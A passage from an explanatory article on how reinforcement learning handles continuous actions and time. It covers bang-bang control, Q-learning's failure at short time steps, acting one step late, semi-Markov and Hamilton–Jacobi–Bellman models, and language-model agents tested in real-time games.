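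Control theory explains why. Suppose the state $s$ changes at the rate $f(s)+g(s)\,a$, where the action $a$ is between −1 and 1. The agent earns a reward $r(s)$ and pays a cost $c(a)$ for its effort. By Pontryagin's maximum principle, an optimal action at each moment maximises

$$r(s)-c(a)+p\,\bigl(f(s)+g(s)\,a\bigr)$$

where $p$ measures how much a small change in the state is worth later. (If the state consists of several numbers, $p$ contains one value for each.) The cost of effort determines the form of the best action:

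- If effort is free, the expression is a straight line in $a$, so its maximum is at one end. The best action is 1 if $p\,g(s)$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. A cart that has to reach a point and stop there as soon as possible should accelerate fully and then brake fully.
- If the cost is $|a|$, the best action is −1, 0 or 1.
- If the cost is $a^2$, the best action is $p\,g(s)/2$, or the nearest limit if this is out of range. Intermediate values are then necessary.

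When $p\,g(s)$ is exactly zero and effort is not penalised, the principle does not determine the action, and an intermediate value may be best. Even then, switching quickly between the extremes can be a good substitute. A heater that runs at full power for three seconds out of ten warms a room about as much as one that runs at 30 per cent throughout, because the room's temperature changes slowly. Seyde and colleagues suggest that the mass of a robot's body smooths out abrupt commands in the same way.

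The exceptions mostly fit the theory. In one task, an agent has to swing a pole upright on a cart and keep it there, with a penalty for effort. The agent limited to extreme action values succeeded, but kept incurring the penalty while balancing the pole, when small corrections would have been enough. Seyde and colleagues also trained policies to copy a continuous teacher, and the copies limited to extreme values did well on every task except walking with a humanoid body.

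Extreme actions also help an agent explore, because they take it further from where it started. In some tasks with rare rewards and a penalty for effort, the continuous policies learned to do almost nothing and earned no reward, while the policies with extreme actions found the reward. Final scores therefore depend on both how well a set of actions can solve a task and how easily an agent can learn with it.

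These results reflect the design of the benchmarks more than what would work on robots, because many of the tasks do not penalize effort or abrupt movement. On a real machine, constantly switching between full forward and full reverse wastes energy and wears out the motors and gears.

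## What changes when the world does not wait for the agent's turn?

The standard interface also divides time into discrete steps, and the world does not change while the agent computes its next action. This is true of chess without a clock, but a moving warehouse robot that takes two seconds to decide keeps rolling while it does so.

Leike defends discrete steps by citing the discrete frequencies of a robot's electronics, but these differ from part to part. Each second, the camera might take 30 images and the motors accept 1,000 commands, while the processor goes through billions of cycles. The electronics do not determine which of these is the step, or what happens in the world during it. The formal model also ignores computing time, so a program that applies a policy in a millisecond has the same value as one that takes an hour to apply the same policy.

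### When actions stop making a difference

*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) shows that deep Q-learning, a common way of learning, breaks down as time steps get shorter. Shorter steps should help, because the agent can react sooner and loses nothing. If steps are half as long, it can still act as before by giving every command twice.

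Suppose the state $s$ is a number that changes at the rate $F(s,a)$ while the agent takes action $a$. The reward is $r(s,a)$ per second and the discount is $\gamma$ per second. Let $V(s)$ be the value of following the agent's policy from $s$, and $Q_\delta(s,a)$ the value of taking action $a$ for $\delta$ seconds and following the policy after that. If $s'$ is the state at the end of the step, then for small $\delta$

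$$Q_\delta(s,a)\approx r(s,a)\,\delta+\gamma^{\delta}\,V(s')$$
$$V(s')\approx V(s)+V'(s)\,F(s,a)\,\delta,\qquad \gamma^{\delta}\approx 1+\delta\ln\gamma$$
$$Q_\delta(s,a)\approx V(s)+\delta\,\bigl(r(s,a)+V'(s)\,F(s,a)+V(s)\ln\gamma\bigr)$$

Only the part in brackets depends on the action, and it is multiplied by $\delta$. Halving the step therefore halves the differences in value between actions. In the limit, every action has the same value as the state, so the values can no longer be used to tell which action is best.

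Suppose keeping a heater on is better than keeping it off by 0.002 per second. With ten-second steps, the two action values differ by 0.02, and a neural network that estimates each value to within 0.005 ranks them correctly. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the values differ by only 0.00002, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the network's errors.

Tallec and colleagues build on a remedy that Leemon Baird proposed in 1994. The agent learns $V(s)$ and, separately, the advantage $(Q_\delta(s,a)-V(s))/\delta$, which tends to the part in brackets. For the heater, the advantages of on and off differ by 0.002 however short the step is. Three other settings also have to change with the step:

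- The discount per step has to be $\gamma^\delta$. An agent that keeps a discount of 0.9 per step while its steps shrink to a hundredth of a second ignores almost everything beyond the next 0.66 seconds.
- The learning rate has to shrink in proportion to $\delta$. If it shrinks more slowly, the network's parameters can grow without limit in almost no time, and if it shrinks faster, they hardly move.
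- Exploration needs noise that changes gradually. If the agent picks a random action in one step out of ten, at a hundred steps per second, the random choices average out and the room never gets noticeably warmer or colder than usual.

The experiments used five simulated tasks and steps from 0.05 down to 0.0005 seconds, with five runs for each setting. The new method worked reasonably well at every step length on a pendulum, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". Tallec and colleagues also ran DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains a deterministic policy with a critic. Shorter steps made DDPG worse on the ant and on a running "cheetah", and more erratic on the pendulum. The results for balancing a pole were too noisy to interpret, and the new method's performance on the cheetah also depended on the step length. The derivation above needs a smooth $V$, but Tallec and colleagues suspect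 that the cheetah's value function has jumps, because the cheetah can end up walking on its head or its back.

Their proofs also assume that the world is deterministic. In 2023, Yanwei Jia and Xun Yu Zhou developed a theory for random systems that vary continuously. The agent in their theory learns a similar rate of advantage, and the theory does not depend on a choice of step length.

### Acting one step late

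A good choice of step length does not stop the world from moving while the agent computes. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent exactly one step to select each action. While the state changes from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ under action $a_t$, the agent is already computing $a_{t+1}$, and it has to do so from $s_t$ because it has not seen $s_{t+1}$ yet. The next state and action therefore have the joint probability

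$$p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;\pi(a_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The policy needs to depend on the pending action $a_t$ as well as the current state, because both affect the state the world will be in when the new action takes effect.

For example, a box moves along a conveyor at one cell per step. A gripper above it can move 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. The gripper starts one cell behind the box, moving at the same speed. If the world waits for the gripper to act, a sensible rule is to move 2 cells when behind, 1 when level and 0 when ahead. The table shows the gripper's position relative to the box.

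| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World waits | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step late, same rule | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| One step late, rule uses the pending action | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the delay, the same rule makes the gripper swing back and forth forever, and it is level with the box only a third of the time. At step 1 the agent still observes the gripper behind the box and commands a second burst of speed, although the first has yet to take effect. If the agent applies the rule to the position the gripper will have after the pending action, the gripper draws level one step late and then stays level.

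Ramstedt and Pal prove that acting in real time is equivalent to taking turns in an environment whose state includes the pending action. They note that it is also equivalent to an MDP with a constant delay of one step. The standard interface can therefore describe the delay, and finite sets remain finite. In the example, three relative positions and three pending actions make nine states, and a delay of $d$ steps makes $3\times3^d$ states. In Leike's general model, one does not need to enlarge the state, because the history already contains the pending actions.

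Learning still becomes harder. Ramstedt and Pal found that soft actor-critic did worse in real-time versions of simulated robot tasks. Choosing an action at first changes only which action is pending, so the algorithm needs two updates instead of one to learn the action's effect on the world. Their algorithm, RTAC, takes this delay into account. It learned faster and got more reward than soft actor-critic under the same delay. On four of six tasks, it also beat soft actor-critic running without the delay, but they attribute this to RTAC's use of one network for both policy and critic, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of the delay.

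With a fixed delay, the agent also cannot choose how long to think. Suppose workers keep taking boxes off the conveyor, so that each box has a 0.9 probability of remaining after each step. The gripper identifies the right box with probability 0.6 after one step of thought, 0.9 after three and 0.99 after ten. Its chance of gripping the right box is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, 0.9 × 0.9³ = 0.66 or 0.99 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. Thinking for three steps is best here, whereas ten would be best if the world waited.

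Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Process*, trained simple learning agents on a similar problem, with deadlines and five levels of deliberation, where slower levels were more accurate. One agent learned in a version where deliberation took no time. When they tested it in a version where deliberation did take time, it chose the slowest level in 94 per cent of episodes, missed the deadline in 79 per cent and succeeded in 16 per cent. An agent that had also trained in the timed version missed no deadlines and succeeded in 47 per cent. The direction of this result is hardly surprising, since the slowest level is the best choice when deliberation takes no time.

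### Time without fixed steps

Other models drop the fixed step. In a semi-Markov decision process, each action lasts for a time $\tau$ that may be random, and the agent chooses again only when the action ends. If $R$ is the discounted reward collected on the way, the optimal value satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[R+\gamma^{\tau}\,V(s')\bigr]$$

Discounting by elapsed time suits the warehouse planner, whose actions are whole trips. Suppose one trip takes 20 seconds and ends in a state worth 10, while another takes 50 seconds and ends in a state worth 12, with no reward on the way. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, the trips are worth 8.2 and 7.3, so the planner should choose the short one. If each trip counted as one step, both would be discounted equally and the long one would look better.

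In a semi-Markov decision process, the state and the action determine the probabilities of both the action's duration and the next state. In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh showed that any MDP gives rise to such a process when the agent chooses among "options", which are policies that run until a stopping condition holds.

If the agent can change its action at any instant, the optimal value satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation instead:

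$$-V(s)\ln\gamma=\max_a\bigl(r(s,a)+V'(s)\,F(s,a)\bigr)$$

The equation follows from the derivation above because $Q_\delta$ and $V$ agree for the best action, so the part in brackets must be zero. An agent following Pontryagin's principle also maximises the right-hand side, with $V'(s)$ as the worth $p$ of a small change in the state. The equation assumes the agent sees the state continuously and responds without delay. In this form it also requires a differentiable $V$ and no randomness, though mathematicians have extended it to functions with kinks and to random systems. Solving it on a grid runs into the curse of dimensionality.

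A robot can react sooner than the agent in a semi-Markov decision process, which must wait until its action ends, but not instantly, as the agent in the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation does. Li and colleagues therefore treat actions and observations as separate streams of events. At each clock tick, the agent may start any set of actions, including none, and any number of observations may arrive, while earlier actions continue. Ten possible actions give $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible sets, so this interface can be finite too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a POMDP with a large enough state can represent the same situations.

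In one simulation of a patrol that had to respond to alarms, a controller that could interrupt its work at any tick dealt with 91 per cent of them. Another controller had the same actions but had to finish its current task first, and it dealt with 52 per cent.

### Language models against the clock

Language models reason by writing text, so better reasoning usually takes longer. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tested how this delay affects agents' performance in three games: crossing a busy road, Snake, and cooking with a partner. The game advances after the time it takes the agent to write a set number of tokens. If the agent has not chosen an action by then, the game uses a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

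An agent that planned at length with the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 averaged 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per step, but 0.05 with 4,000. A reactive agent based on DeepSeek V3 answered in time, but its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones. Wen and colleagues then ran both models in parallel. R1 kept reasoning while V3 used R1's partial reasoning to choose an action at every step. The combined agent's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 with less time, and from 0.88 to 0.50 on harder games.

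It also scored highest when a real clock replaced the token count, though its lead in Snake was small (0.45 against 0.37). In that test the world moved once every six minutes, which is slow.

Wen and colleagues left the models unchanged. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in much faster games. They started with training in a world that waits, then added three changes one after another. The table shows the rewards in Snake.

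| Training | 200 tokens per step | 50 tokens per step | 50 tokens, unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|---|
| World waits | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| World keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| + new observations arrive during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| + game speeds up gradually over training | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

New observations helped most when the agent had time to use them. At the highest speed, the gradual increase made a large difference on familiar tasks but hardly any on a task absent from training. Learning to think quickly may therefore partly mean learning a particular game. Reasoning was still worthwhile under pressure, since even at the highest speed, the models that had learned to reason in a moving world did at least as well as one that had learned to answer without reasoning.

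Much stronger models have the same difficulty. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) ran each of 100 small visual games live, slowed down or paused between the model's actions. In one game, the player enters a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. The models saw screenshots and acted with a mouse and keyboard. At the highest difficulty, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the following shares of the games.

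| Speed of the game | Low reasoning effort | Very high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| live | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| paused while the model thinks | 58% | 75% |

More reasoning clearly helped only when the model had time for it during the game. At a 64th of the normal speed, a ten-second response takes up about 0.16 seconds of game time, which is comparable to a person's reaction time. Astra still did 18 points worse at that speed than with the game paused, so slow responses do not explain all its failures.

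The live scores are low partly because Aggarwal and Welleck had coding agents search each game for ways to avoid acting in real time, and remove those ways. Still, one of the authors, who hadn't seen the games before, solved 9 of 20 randomly chosen games live, averaging 2.2 minutes per game. Astra took 7.2 minutes per attempt.

When Astra could write and run code, its live success rate at very high effort rose from 9 to 31 per cent. For the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key in the image and clicked on it within 200 milliseconds. The model decides only what the script should do, much as the warehouse planner leaves the motors to other software. For the model, running a script is one long action in a semi-Markov decision process. This works only if the model can anticipate what the script will need to recognise, and the script is hard to write when a program cannot reliably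 extract that information from the screen.
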